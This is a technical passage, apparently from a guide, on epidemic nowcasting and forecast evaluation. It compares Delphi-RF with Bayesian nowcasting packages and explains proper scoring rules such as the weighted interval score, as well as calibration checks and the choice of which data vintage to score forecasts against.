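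A long target lag L brings the target closer to the final count, but it also makes the newest training example at least L days old. Tang and colleagues chose a lag by which about 90% of reports are in, up to a maximum of 60 days. They used 60 days for insurance claims, 45 for antigen tests and 14 for Massachusetts COVID-19 cases. With a 60-day lag and a 180-day training window, the training data are between 60 and 240 days old.

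For insurance claims, the typical error on the day of first release was about 26% with a 180-day window and 23% with a 365-day window. After two weeks of revisions, it fell to 13% and 11%, while the uncorrected counts were still off by about 20%. Accuracy fell during the Omicron wave, when reporting patterns changed abruptly and the coefficients still reflected data from two months earlier. Tang and colleagues removed periods with prolonged reporting problems from the claims and test data, so a forecaster working in real time should expect somewhat larger errors.

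They compared Delphi-RF with two Bayesian packages, epinowcast and NobBS, which model the epidemic curve and the reporting delays together, with uncertainty about each. On the daily COVID-19 data, Delphi-RF was consistently more accurate than NobBS and about as accurate as epinowcast. On weekly flu data, Delphi-RF was the most accurate of the three at first release. Epinowcast was more accurate after three weeks, when all three had errors below 2.5%. *Gaussian Process Nowcasting* (2021) reports that NobBS can't pick up fast changes in the delay, which may partly explain why it did worse on the COVID-19 data.

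The largest difference is in computing time, here in seconds for one place and one report date:

| Data | Delphi-RF, including fitting | epinowcast | NobBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts COVID-19 cases, daily | 7 | 406 | 24 |
| Insurance claims, daily | 25 | 2,387 | 96 |
| Puerto Rico dengue, weekly | 7 | 65 | 8 |
| US flu-like illness, weekly | 2 | 18 | 6 |

Tang and colleagues describe Delphi-RF as 10 to 100 times faster than existing methods. That is about right for epinowcast, but NobBS takes only 1.2 to 4 times as long as Delphi-RF if Delphi-RF is refitted for every nowcast. Delphi-RF's speed advantage is larger when a fitted model is reused, because a new nowcast then takes less than a second.

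These differences matter in a backtest, which repeats the nowcast many times. With 139 weekly origins and 50 states, backtesting the insurance claims would require 6,950 nowcasts. Run one after another on the same computer, they would take about two days with Delphi-RF and more than six months with epinowcast.

Tang and colleagues did not test Delphi-RF against a chain-ladder nowcast, so it is unclear how much its regression improves on simple division. Wolffram and colleagues report that, in an earlier study, the chain-ladder method performed about as well as more sophisticated ones, so baselinenowcast is a sensible first choice for counts. Delphi-RF is more useful for percentages, which can be revised in either direction, and for daily data with strong calendar effects. The Bayesian packages are practical when there are only a few series.

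### Whether nowcasting improves the forecasts that follow

A more accurate estimate of last week's count doesn't guarantee a better forecast for next month. Wolffram and colleagues tested this on German SARI admissions from November 2023 to September 2024, when first releases were about 75% complete. They ran three forecasting models with four versions of the recent data: the full nowcast, the uncorrected counts, a series without the latest count, and the final values, which weren't available at the time.

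Forecasts based on the nowcast were better than those that used uncorrected counts or dropped the latest count, mainly at short horizons. For the simplest of the three models, dropping the latest count worked slightly better three and four weeks ahead. Forecasts based on the nowcast were almost as good as those based on the final values, and for two models they were sometimes better. Wolffram and colleagues suggest that the nowcast widened the forecasts of these two models, which had been too narrow. The study covers a single season of national data with fairly stable reporting.

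They also forecast admissions by age group. They had few old vintages of these counts, so they applied the overall reporting delay to every group. The resulting nowcasts for the latest two weeks were much too narrow, and some of the forecasts built on them were also too narrow.

Brooks found smaller gains for US flu, where revisions are modest. Correcting past values raised the log score from −2.75 to −2.69 at one week ahead and changed it by no more than 0.01 at two to four weeks. It improved forecasts of the week the flu season began far more, raising the score from −1.89 to −1.38. The season begins when flu activity crosses a threshold, so a small revision can change the starting week after an uncorrected model has treated it as certain.

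Partly complete data were also useful for norovirus in England in the winter of 2023/24. *An application of nowcasting methods* found that using these data worked better than discarding them and forecasting the missing days, though the results depended on consistent reporting.

### Refitting the nowcast at every origin

The nowcast is part of the method under test, so the backtest must refit it at every forecast origin, using only that origin's vintage. Estimating completeness once from the whole archive leaks later data into earlier forecasts. In the slowdown example, a tester who knows that week 4 was 70% complete divides 140 by 0.70 and gets exactly 200, whereas the forecaster would have got 175.

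epinowcast's *Example nowcast performance evaluation for model specification* includes code for this loop. At each date, it keeps only rows reported before that date, rebuilds the reporting triangle, refits the nowcast and draws 1,000 samples. On synthetic data with 15 weekly dates, the 90% intervals contained 89% of the later counts. Scoring the nowcast separately like this helps the tester see whether a poor forecast came from the nowcast or from the forecasting model.

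Tang and colleagues refitted Delphi-RF only every 30 days on the insurance and test data to save time. Using old coefficients doesn't leak future information, so refitting less often is acceptable if the forecaster would refit on the same schedule.

Refitting also limits how early the first origin can be. Wolffram and colleagues used 15 weeks of data to estimate the delays and 15 more to estimate the nowcast errors, so they needed 30 weeks of vintages before their first forecast. Delphi-RF with a 60-day target lag and a 180-day window needs about eight months of vintages.

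The nowcast and the older data must also refer to the same version of the count. If the nowcast predicts counts at a lag when 90% of reports are in, but the older counts are complete, the combined series drops by 10% where the nowcast begins. The forecasting model will treat this drop as a decline in cases. The tester can prevent this by using the value published for each older count at the same target lag.

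## Scoring a predicted distribution of counts

Epidemic forecasters mostly use scoring rules in which lower scores are better. Suppose that at the end of week 4 in the five-week example, a model forecasts week 5 with a median of 180 and an 80% interval from 140 to 230. The settled count is 250, so the forecast was too low, and the score measures how bad the miss was. Scoring against an earlier published value, 200 or 240, would give the same forecast a better score.

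### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters can't expect to improve their score by reporting anything other than what they believe. Write S(P, y) for the score of forecast P when the count turns out to be y. If a forecaster believes that the count Y follows the distribution Q, the condition is

E[S(Q, Y)] ≤ E[S(P, Y)] for every alternative forecast P

The rule is *strictly* proper if Q is the only forecast that reaches the minimum.

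Some natural-looking scores reward exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of more than 250 admissions next week and reports a probability p. The score is the absolute difference between p and the outcome (1 if it happens, 0 if not), and lower is better. Reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, but reporting 100% gives 0.30. The Brier score fixes this by squaring the difference, so that reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21 and reporting 100% still gives 0.30. Held and Meyer (2018), in *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data*, advise against using the absolute version at all.

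Propriety matters even in a backtest, where nobody has a reason to misreport a forecast, because a modeller who picks settings by an improper score will end up with a model that exaggerates as a forecaster trying to game that score would.

A proper score guarantees only that the true distribution gets the best average score in the long run. Every real epidemic model is imperfect, and Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently, even with unlimited data.

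Held and Meyer's own results show how large the disagreement can be. They forecast flu-like illness in Switzerland up to 30 weeks ahead in four seasons, using five methods. One was a negative binomial model from the R package surveillance. It came second on the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which uses only the forecast's mean μ and standard deviation σ,

DSS(F, y) = (y − μ)²/σ² + 2 log σ

and last on the log score. Another model had the smallest point errors and the worst Dawid–Sebastiani score. A simple forecast based on the same calendar weeks of earlier years beat all the others on both probabilistic scores. Four seasons are too few to settle which method is best, but they are enough to show why Held and Meyer recommend computing several scores.

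### The log score

The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the observed count:

LogS(F, y) = −log p(y)

A Poisson forecast with a mean of 2 gives a probability of 27% to two cases and 0.09% to eight. Its score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the observed count, which is 1.3 if two cases occur and 7.1 if eight do. Some researchers leave out the minus sign, as in the flu nowcasting results from Brooks, so higher scores are better.

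The log score depends only on the probability the forecast gave to the observed count. Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* with two forecasts of the number of goals in a football match. Both give 35% to the actual result, two goals, so their log scores are identical, even though one puts much of its remaining probability on results far from two.

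If a forecast gives the observed count zero probability, the log score is infinite. The CDC's flu challenges therefore capped the penalty at 10. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, note that the cap makes the score improper. If a forecaster thinks an outcome has a 1 in 10,000 chance, reporting that chance gives a penalty of 9.2 instead of 10 when the outcome occurs, which lowers the expected penalty by 0.00008. Reporting zero and moving the probability to the other outcomes lowers it more, by about 0.0001. The incentive to report zero is tiny, but the cap also gives the same penalty to a forecast that ruled the outcome out and one that gave it a 1 in 30,000 chance. *A two-parameter, minimal-data model to predict dengue cases* (2025) still uses the cap, on forecasts grouped into bins.

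Until the 2018–19 season, the flu challenge also used a more lenient version, which gave credit for probability placed near the observed value. This version is also improper, and it gives forecasters a large incentive to misreport their beliefs. Suppose one, two and three cases are equally likely and the score counts probability within one case of the outcome. The honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.27, while a forecaster who claims to be certain of two cases always gets a penalty of zero.

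The log score suits models that give an explicit probability for every count. It works badly with samples because it is infinite whenever no sample equals the observed count, which happens often when counts are large. A roughly normal forecast centred on 10,000 with a standard deviation of 2,000 gives no single count more than about a 0.02% chance, so 1,000 samples will miss even the most likely count about 82% of the time. Smoothing the samples into a continuous curve keeps the score finite, but the curve may be a poor approximation for whole numbers, and the scoringutils software doesn't compute the log score for integer samples. If the model draws each count from a known distribution, such as a negative binomial whose mean varies by simulated path, it is better to average those distributions over the paths and use the average to calculate the probability of the observed count.

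### The ranked probability score

The ranked probability score (RPS) compares cumulative probabilities, so a near miss costs less than a wild one:

RPS(F, y) = Σ (F(k) − 1(y ≤ k))², summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

F(k) is the forecast probability of k cases or fewer, and 1(y ≤ k) equals 1 if the observed count is k or fewer and 0 otherwise. Suppose a forecast gives 20% to no cases, 50% to one and 30% to two, so its cumulative probabilities are 0.2, 0.7 and 1. If two cases occur, the score is 0.2² + 0.7² + 0² = 0.53. If one occurs, it is 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13. The sum must start at k = 0, as it does in the formula on RDocumentation. Some printed versions start at k = 1, which omits the term that scores the forecast probability of a week without cases.

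The RPS is the whole-number version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which Waghmare and Ziegel describe as the most popular score in meteorology for real-valued quantities. Both scores are in units of cases, and both equal the absolute error when the forecast is a single number.

For samples there is a convenient equivalent:

CRPS = (average distance between the samples and y) − ½ (average distance between pairs of samples)

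With three samples for week 5, at 140, 180 and 230, the distances from 250 are 110, 70 and 20, which average 66.7. The average distance over all nine ordered pairs of samples, including each sample with itself, is 40. Subtracting half of this from the first average gives a score of 66.7 − 20 = 46.7. The appendix of the scoringutils paper prints this formula with its sign reversed, so anyone who codes it from there will rank the worst forecasts as best.

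### The weighted interval score

Forecast hubs collect quantiles, which are not enough to compute the log score or the exact CRPS, so they use the weighted interval score (WIS). *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting from wastewater data, calls WIS the de facto standard in the field.

It builds on the *interval score*, which grades a single central prediction interval. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α,

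IS = (u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if y is below l, or + (2/α)(y − u) if y is above u

The score penalizes a forecast for the width of its interval and, when the observed count falls outside the interval, adds a penalty proportional to the distance from the nearest endpoint. The penalty per case of distance increases with the interval's nominal coverage, from 10 for an 80% interval to 40 for a 95% interval.

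The WIS combines K such intervals with the absolute error of the median m:

WIS = (½ |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) ISₖ) / (K + ½)

For the week 5 forecast, K = 1 and α = 0.2:

1. The interval from 140 to 230 is 90 wide, and the observed 250 is 20 above the top. The interval score is 90 + 10 × 20 = 290.
2. The median is off by 250 − 180 = 70.
3. WIS = (0.5 × 70 + 0.1 × 290)/1.5 = 64/1.5 ≈ 42.7.

The total is the sum of a part for spread and a part for predicting too low. The interval's width contributes 0.1 × 90/1.5 = 6.0. The median error and the interval penalty together contribute (35 + 20)/1.5 = 36.7, which is called *underprediction*. If the observed count had been below the median, the second part would have been called *overprediction*.

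Scoring the forecast as three quantiles gives the same result, which makes it a useful check on code. A quantile q at level τ scores 2τ(y − q) if the count y is above q and 2(1 − τ)(q − y) if it is below. The 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles here score 22, 70 and 36, which average 42.7.

Other forecasts for the same week show what the score rewards:

| Forecast for week 5 | Spread | Underprediction | WIS |
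|---|---|---|---|
| Median 180, interval 140 to 230 | 6.0 | 36.7 | 42.7 |
| Median 180, interval 100 to 300 | 13.3 | 23.3 | 36.7 |
| 180, with no uncertainty | 0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Median 250, interval 200 to 300 | 6.7 | 0 | 6.7 |

Widening the interval improved the score here because the median was poor. If the forecast had been centred on the right number, the extra width would only have made the score worse.

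The split is most useful on averages over many forecasts. Bracher and colleagues applied it to two models from the 2016–17 flu challenge, which had average scores of 0.25 and 0.35 percentage points. The models' intervals were similar in width, so nearly all of the difference in scores came from misses. But a large underprediction part doesn't prove that a model is biased, since even a well-calibrated forecast can have more of one kind of miss than the other.

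COVID-19 hubs and recent papers such as *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) use 11 intervals, from 10% to 98%, plus the median, for a total of 23 quantiles. With many evenly spaced intervals, the WIS approaches the CRPS. The hubs' quantiles lie closer together at the extremes, so their WIS gives the tails slightly more weight than the CRPS does.

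### Different scalings of the WIS

WIS values from different papers may not be comparable, because the formulas vary. An earlier preprint by Bracher and colleagues divided by K + 1 and gave the median twice the weight, which changes 42.7 to 49.5. A 2014 energy forecasting competition used half the current WIS, which gives 21.3. Halving every score leaves the ratio between two models' scores unchanged, but changing the weight of the median can alter their ranking. K also sometimes stands for the number of quantiles instead of the number of intervals.

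The formula printed in *EpiFlow* multiplies the width by α/2 but not the penalties. With that formula, the 20-case miss in the example would add 200 to the sum instead of 20. The mistake may be only in the typesetting and not in the code, but a reader can't tell from the formula. A write-up should therefore state the formula, the quantile levels and the software. Comparing a hand-calculated score for the week 5 forecast with the program's score takes a minute and catches most errors.

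### Which score suits which format

| Forecast stored as | Log score | RPS or CRPS | WIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each count | Exact | Exact | Needs quantiles read off first |
| Samples | Unreliable, often infinite | Easy, from the sample formula | Needs quantiles estimated first |
| Quantiles | Not available | Approximated by the WIS | Exact |

Estimating extreme quantiles takes many samples; with only 100, the 1% quantile depends on the lowest one or two. If a backtest compares a sampling model with hub forecasts, the tester should convert the samples to the hub's quantile levels and score both with the WIS, so that any difference in score comes from the forecasts.

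Bracher and colleagues explain that interpolating between quantiles to recover a log score fails at the extremes. The file contains no information about the distribution outside the 98% interval, so the analyst would have to invent the tails. Even with a perfectly calibrated model, about one observation a week across 50 states will fall outside that interval, and those few cases would dominate the average log score.

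### How each score treats a badly missed outcome

The scores differ most when the forecast is badly wrong. Bracher and colleagues compare two negative binomial forecasts of the number of hospital beds needed. Forecast F has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and forecast G has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The observed number is 190, far above both means.

| | 95% quantile | Log score | WIS |
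|---|---|---|---|
| F | 118 | 9.37 | 103.9 |
| G | 128 | 9.69 | 87.8 |

F has the better log score because its heavier upper tail gave 190 a slightly higher probability, but G has the better WIS because its quantiles were closer to 190. Once the count is above every quantile, each further case adds exactly one to the WIS, whereas the amount it can add to the log score has no limit. A Poisson forecast with a mean of 2 has a log score of 7.1 if eight cases occur and 30.5 if twenty occur, so a single bad week can outweigh months of good forecasts.

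Hospital bed planning has been used to argue for both the WIS and the log score. Bracher and colleagues think G was more useful to a hospital because its pessimistic scenario called for ten more beds. In the scoringutils paper, Bosse and colleagues suggest the log score for bed planning because it severely penalizes overconfidence, and a planner may prefer a forecast that is too cautious. If each missing bed does about the same harm, the WIS measures that harm reasonably well, but the log score is the better test if the hospital needs above all to know which numbers are practically impossible.

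In practice the scores often agree about the best models. When Bracher and colleagues scored 26 models from the 2016–17 flu challenge, the same three ranked highest on every score, and the WIS and CRPS agreed almost perfectly. Two other models did well on the WIS but exceptionally badly on the log score, because their central forecasts were accurate and their tails were too thin. A tester who has explicit probabilities can use this pattern to identify models whose tails need widening.

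### Why scores grow with the counts

Large counts are harder to predict to within a given number of cases, so the WIS and CRPS are higher for large places and at the peaks of waves. If a forecast is perfect and roughly normal with standard deviation σ, its expected CRPS is

σ/√π ≈ 0.56σ

Suppose a count follows a negative binomial distribution with mean μ and variance μ + μ²/10. A perfect forecast has an expected score of about 19 when the mean is 100 (σ = 33) and about 1,785 when the mean is 10,000 (σ = 3,164). The second score is 95 times higher, so in an average over two such places, the one with the lower mean has almost no effect.

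Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, measured how the weighted interval score (WIS) grew with the median forecast in two-week forecasts from the European COVID-19 hub's ensemble. For cases, the WIS was roughly proportional to the median raised to the power 0.88, so when the median was ten times as large, the score was about 7.5 times as high.

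Bracher and colleagues defend this weighting because forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur is a worse failure than forecasting 2 when 4 occur, even though the percentage error is the same. The objection is that a model can then get a good average score by doing well in a few large places at the peak, even if it always misses the start of a wave.

### Scoring log(count + 1)

Bosse and colleagues propose also scoring the logarithms of the counts. The tester adds one to the observed count and to every quantile or sample, takes natural logs, and computes the WIS or CRPS. The score remains proper because it treats the forecast as a forecast of the logged count.

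The next table applies this to the week 5 forecast, the same forecast with every number ten times larger, and a forecast for a small county. That last forecast is a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2, and no cases occur in the county.

| Median and 80% interval | Observed | WIS of counts | WIS of log(count + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 (140 to 230) | 250 | 42.7 | 0.197 |
| 1,800 (1,400 to 2,300) | 2,500 | 426.7 | 0.198 |
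| 2 (0 to 4) | 0 | 0.9 | 0.473 |

On the log scale, the first two forecasts score almost the same because they are wrong by the same proportion. For small errors, the difference between the logs of the predicted and observed counts is close to the percentage error.

The log score of an outcome is unrelated to the score of a logged count, though the two are easy to confuse. The choice of scale doesn't affect how models compare on the log score, since the difference between two models' log scores is the same whether the forecasts are for counts or for their logs.

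Scoring on the log scale also measures how well a model forecasts the growth rate. Suppose there are 1,000 cases now and the true growth rate is 10% a week, compounded continuously, so there will be 1,492 in four weeks. A model that forecasts no growth predicts 1,000, and one that forecasts 20% a week predicts 2,226. Both growth rates are off by 10 percentage points, and on the log scale both errors are 0.4. In cases, however, the errors are 492 and 734, so the ordinary WIS favours models that err on the low side.

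Scoring on the log scale instead of in raw counts can change which model looks best. Bosse and colleagues scored seven models that had forecast cases and deaths in 32 European countries between March 2021 and December 2022. For a single forecast, the two scales mostly gave the same ranking. Rankings by average score differed considerably, because overshooting a peak dominated the scores in raw counts, while missing an upswing from low numbers had much more weight on the log scale. The hub's ensemble ranked first on both scales.

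The main weakness of log scoring is how it handles small places. The forecast for the small county in the table was perfect, but a Poisson count with a mean of 2 is zero by chance in 14% of weeks. The forecast's score of 0.473 is more than twice that of the forecast that missed by 70 cases. If a backtest covers mostly small counties, the average score will mainly reflect chance differences between zero, one and two cases. Intervals that include zero are also very wide on the log scale, which is one reason the European hub's baseline model fared worse on that scale.

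Adding a larger number before taking logs reduces this effect. Adding 10 instead of 1 lowers the small county's score from 0.473 to 0.083 but barely changes the week 5 forecast's score, from 0.197 to 0.189. The added number makes little difference to counts more than five times its size. Adding a very large number gives almost the same weighting as using unlogged counts. In the hub data, adding 0.001 gave the smallest countries the largest weight. Since the choice of number affects the ranking, the tester should make it before seeing any scores.

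Log scoring also fails for negative observed values, because adding one doesn't make them positive. Bosse and colleagues removed all negative values and the weeks that the hub had flagged as anomalies, together about 13% of the observations, so their comparison describes how models perform when reporting is fairly clean. The ordinary WIS can still be computed for negative values. If no forecast has a quantile below zero, an observed count of −70 adds exactly 70 to every model's score compared with a count of zero. This inflates every model's average but doesn't change the differences between models.

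Several smaller mistakes can spoil a log-scale comparison:

- Computing the WIS first and then taking its logarithm makes the score improper. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues where the true spread was 1, a forecaster did best by reporting 0.9.
- Dividing by the count that later occurred can have the same effect. Dividing by the last count known at the forecast origin is fine, provided it comes from that origin's vintage.
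- Running totals look deceptively easy. If 10,000 cases came before week 5, forecasting a total of 10,180 instead of 10,250 is an error of 0.007 in logs, against 0.33 for the weekly count.
- Scores in base-10 logs, as in *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data* (2025), are 2.3 times smaller than scores in natural logs.

Reporting scores on both scales takes almost no extra work. A national agency planning bed numbers should probably rank models by the ordinary WIS, while a team that wants early warning of new waves should probably use the log version.

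### Interval coverage

A score combines calibration and sharpness, which are worth checking separately. *Calibration* is how well the stated probabilities agree with what happens, and *sharpness* is how narrow the forecasts are, regardless of what happens. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, set the goal of making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

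The simplest check is interval coverage, the share of observed counts that fall inside the prediction intervals. For continuous quantities, 80% intervals should contain about 80% of outcomes. For small counts, this rule is wrong even if the forecast is perfect. Here are the probabilities for a Poisson count with a mean of 2:

| Count | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 13.5% | 27.1% | 27.1% | 18.0% | 9.0% | 3.6% |
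| That count or fewer | 13.5% | 40.6% | 67.7% | 85.7% | 94.7% | 98.3% |

The 25% quantile is 1, the first count at which the cumulative probability reaches 25%, and the 75% quantile is 3. The central 50% interval therefore runs from 1 to 3 and contains 27.1 + 27.1 + 18.0 ≈ 72% of outcomes. The 80% interval, from 0 to 4, contains 95%. A tester who expected 50% and 80% would conclude that the intervals were far too wide and might narrow them, which would make a perfect forecast worse. The effect is much smaller with a mean of 100, where the 50% interval, from 93 to 107, covers about 55%.

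The fair comparison for an interval's observed coverage is the probability that the forecast assigns to the interval, including both ends. To calculate the expected coverage, the tester adds up each forecast's probabilities for the counts from the lower to the upper limit, or takes the share of samples in that range, and averages the results over all forecasts. A file of quantiles doesn't contain enough information for this calculation, so coverage for small counts in a hub's files needs cautious interpretation.

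Averaging over different kinds of forecast can also hide errors that cancel out. The example data in the scoringutils paper include 128 case forecasts and 128 death forecasts by the European hub's baseline model:

| | 50% intervals | 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 38% | 73% |
| Deaths | 64% | 99% |
| Both together | 51% | 86% |

The intervals were too narrow for cases and too wide for deaths, so their coverage looks nearly right when the two are pooled. Coverage should therefore be calculated separately for each target and horizon.

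The tester should form these groups using only information available at the forecast origin. Selecting weeks in which cases later surged will make even a perfect model seem to forecast too low, because the selection favours weeks in which the count landed in the upper part of the predicted distribution. Selecting weeks in which the vintage already showed growth doesn't cause this problem.

### The probability integral transform for counts

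Coverage at one or two levels can miss problems elsewhere in the distribution. The *probability integral transform* (PIT) checks the whole distribution using F(y), the forecast probability of a value no higher than the observed one. If the quantity is continuous and the forecasts are calibrated, the histogram of these values is flat between 0 and 1. A U shape means the forecasts are too narrow, a hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a cluster near 1 means they are too low.

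This rule also fails for counts. For the Poisson forecast with a mean of 2, F(y) can only be 0.135, 0.406, 0.677 and so on, so a ten-bar histogram has gaps even if the forecast is perfect.

The randomised PIT fills the gaps by replacing F(y) with a random number drawn uniformly between F(y − 1) and F(y), as in *Warped Dynamic Linear Models for Time Series of Counts* (2021). If two cases occur, the number falls between 0.406 and 0.677. Perfect forecasts again give uniform results, but each run produces a slightly different histogram. The scoringutils paper and the manual page for *pit_histogram_sample* both print this formula with F(y) as the starting point instead of F(y − 1). That version can produce values above 1, which makes it easy to spot.

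A non-randomised version spreads each observation evenly over the range from F(y − 1) to F(y) instead of drawing one number from it, so the histogram is the same every time. An observation of two cases then adds 0.35 to the bar from 0.4 to 0.5, 0.37 to the next and 0.28 to the one after. Paul and Meyer's code for this version, in the R package surveillance, requires the forecast's cumulative probability at −1 to be zero, because otherwise it can't place weeks with no cases correctly.

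If only quantiles are available, the tester can count how many observations fall between each adjacent pair and plot the results as a histogram. Small counts often equal a quantile exactly, and Bracher and colleagues suggest dividing such an observation between the neighbouring bars. If it equals one quantile, half goes to the bar on each side. If it equals two, the three bars get a quarter, a half and a quarter.

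A flat histogram doesn't prove that the forecasts are good. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes whose average moved from one time to the next. An ideal forecaster knew the current average each time, while another always issued the same long-run distribution. Both had flat histograms, as did two others whose forecasts were deliberately distorted. The CRPS does separate the first two, with expected scores of 0.56 for the ideal forecaster and 0.80 for the other. Similarly, an epidemic model can be perfectly calibrated but useless if it issues the same wide forecast every week of the year.

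A model can also score better when its coverage is further from the nominal level. Of the two flu models whose intervals had similar widths, the one with the better WIS had 80% intervals that contained every observation, while the other's contained 88%. Coverage and PIT histograms help explain a score and find faults in a model, but models should be ranked by a proper score. Formal tests of whether a histogram is flat are risky because errors in forecasts for neighbouring weeks and places tend to be correlated. The scoringutils paper advises against these tests in most applied work.

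## Choosing the observed counts to score against

The agency in the five-week example publishes three counts for week 5: 200 when the week closes, 240 a week later and 250 a week after that. The forecast from the last section has a WIS of 12.7 against the first release and 42.7 against the settled count. The choice of count can also decide which of two forecasts wins:

| Count used for scoring | Forecast A: median 180, 80% interval 140 to 230 | Forecast B: median 250, 80% interval 200 to 300 |
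|---|---|---|
| 200 | 12.7 | 23.3 |
| 240 | 32.7 | 10.0 |
| 250 | 42.7 | 6.7 |

Forecast A could come from a model that treats recent counts as final, and forecast B from the same model with a nowcast added. A tester who scores against first releases would conclude that the nowcast made the forecast worse.

### First release, fixed lag or latest vintage

Let x(t, d) be the number of reports for reference week t that arrive d weeks after it closes. For week 5, these are 200, 40 and 10. The three usual scoring targets add up different numbers of them:

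| Target | Sum | Week 5 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | x(t, 0) | 200 | What will the agency announce? |
| Fixed lag L | x(t, 0) + … + x(t, L) | 240 if L = 1 | How many events will the agency know about after L weeks? |
| Latest vintage, from week T | x(t, 0) + … + x(t, T − t) | 250 if T is 7 or later | How many events happened, as far as anyone knows in week T? |

The first release is the right target when a decision depends on it. In November 2021, Germany tied COVID-19 restrictions to a seven-day hospitalisation rate, with thresholds of 3, 6 and 9 per 100,000 people. Officials applied the thresholds to the rate as first published, so anyone predicting when the rules would tighten had to predict the first published rate.

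First releases are a poor measure of the epidemic, though. *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany* (Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) found that the first figure included more than 75% of the eventual hospitalisations in Bremen but less than 50% in Saxony. At those rates, a first figure of 3 would rise to less than 4 in Bremen and to more than 6 in Saxony, which is past the next threshold.

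Scoring against the value at a fixed lag gives every count the same time to be revised. Ahmed (2026), in *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions*, defines this target as the value in force exactly L days after first publication. If the agency hasn't revised the figure by then, the target is the first release. If the archive doesn't reach that date, the target is missing, and the tester should not substitute the latest download. Ahmed uses 180 days for monthly economic series and suggests 90 and 365 days as checks, but has run the procedure only on synthetic data.

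Economists often choose which version of the data to score against by release number instead of by days elapsed. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) scored forecasts of US economic growth against the second available estimate of each quarter. The Philadelphia Fed's *Realistic Evaluation of Real Time Forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* reports the survey's accuracy against several versions of the data, so readers can see how much the choice of version matters.

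A fixed lag doesn't remove the effect of changes in reporting speed. If only 90% of the week 5 reports arrive within a week, instead of the usual 96%, the target is 225 instead of 240. A forecast of 240 that was based on normal reporting then looks 15 cases too high, even though it was right about the epidemic.

### Why the latest vintage treats old and new forecasts differently

Someone who downloads the data at the end of week 5 gets 100, 125, 150, 192 and 200. A forecaster who had predicted every settled count exactly would appear to be right for the first three weeks, 8 too high in week 4 and 50 too high in week 5. The forecasts seem to get worse only because the recent counts have had less time to settle.

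The German study had the same problem. Eight teams made daily nowcasts of the hospitalisation rate from 22 November 2021 to 29 April 2022. Wolffram and colleagues had announced in advance that they would score the nowcasts against the data as of 8 August 2022, which they expected to be stable by then. This left 259 days for revisions to the first day's figure but only 101 for the last day's, and more than 3% of hospitalisations were still missing after 70 days.

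When Wolffram and colleagues rescored the nowcasts against later and later vintages, the scores of seven models kept getting worse because those models had predicted too few hospitalisations. The eighth, ILM, tended to predict too many, so its score improved at first and then levelled off, and its lead over the others grew.

Wolffram and colleagues also tried a target that counted only hospitalisations reported within 40 days. ILM then did about as well as the other models, and the ensembles were clearly best. This comparison also used a different version of ILM, with a maximum delay of 42 days instead of 84. From the start, most other teams had ignored delays beyond about 40 days, so scores against the August target partly depended on the maximum delay each team chose. They concluded that the fixed lag might have been the better choice, since it would have set the same maximum delay for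 every team.

A later count isn't always more useful. The German figures included patients admitted long after a positive test, some probably for reasons other than COVID-19. Wolffram and colleagues doubted whether such late additions are very informative about the pressure on hospitals at the time.

Scoring against the latest vintage works well if the test period ended long before the download. *On the assessment of the ability of measurements, nowcasts, and forecasts* scores the German nowcasts from the 2023 study against data from 8 February 2024. By that date, the counts for the first day had had about 810 days to settle and those for the last day about 650, a difference that hardly matters if revisions had stopped by then. But the scores are not comparable with those in the 2023 study, because they use a different version of the data.

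The margin is often much smaller. Reich, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator*, tested whether case counts improve forecasts of hospital admissions in California and Massachusetts. They treated the data available on 26 July 2022 as final. Counts for the first days of their test period had more than 13 months to settle, but those for the last had only 30 days, and they acknowledge that some recent values may have changed later.

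### Matching the target to what forecasters predicted

A proper score rewards forecasters for stating what they believe about the count they are scored against. If a hub asks for the settled count but scores forecasts against the first release, a forecaster who allows for backfill scores worse than one who ignores it, as forecast B does against forecast A when both are scored against 200.

Forecast hubs haven't always made the target clear. Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023) say in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* that it is unclear whether forecasters should build expected revisions into their forecasts. Teams may also use a different data source from the hub. The US hub scored case and death forecasts against Johns Hopkins data and encouraged teams to use the same data. According to Cramer and colleagues, some teams used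 figures from the New York Times or USAFacts instead, so their scores partly reflect differences between the sources.

In a backtest, the tester can train the model on the same kind of count used to score it. For example, a model trained to predict counts as they stood one week after release should be scored against counts from that same stage.

Converting a forecast from one target to another takes more than adding the expected revision. If F is the first release, D the later revision and M = F + D the mature count, then

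Var(M) = Var(F) + Var(D) + 2 Cov(F, D)

Suppose the forecast of F has a standard deviation of 30 and the revision has a standard deviation of 15. If the two are independent, M has a standard deviation of 33.5. But a large first release is usually followed by a large revision, because the missing share of reports is roughly constant. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of M is 39.7, so a forecaster who assumed independence would issue intervals that are too narrow.

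### Freezing the target

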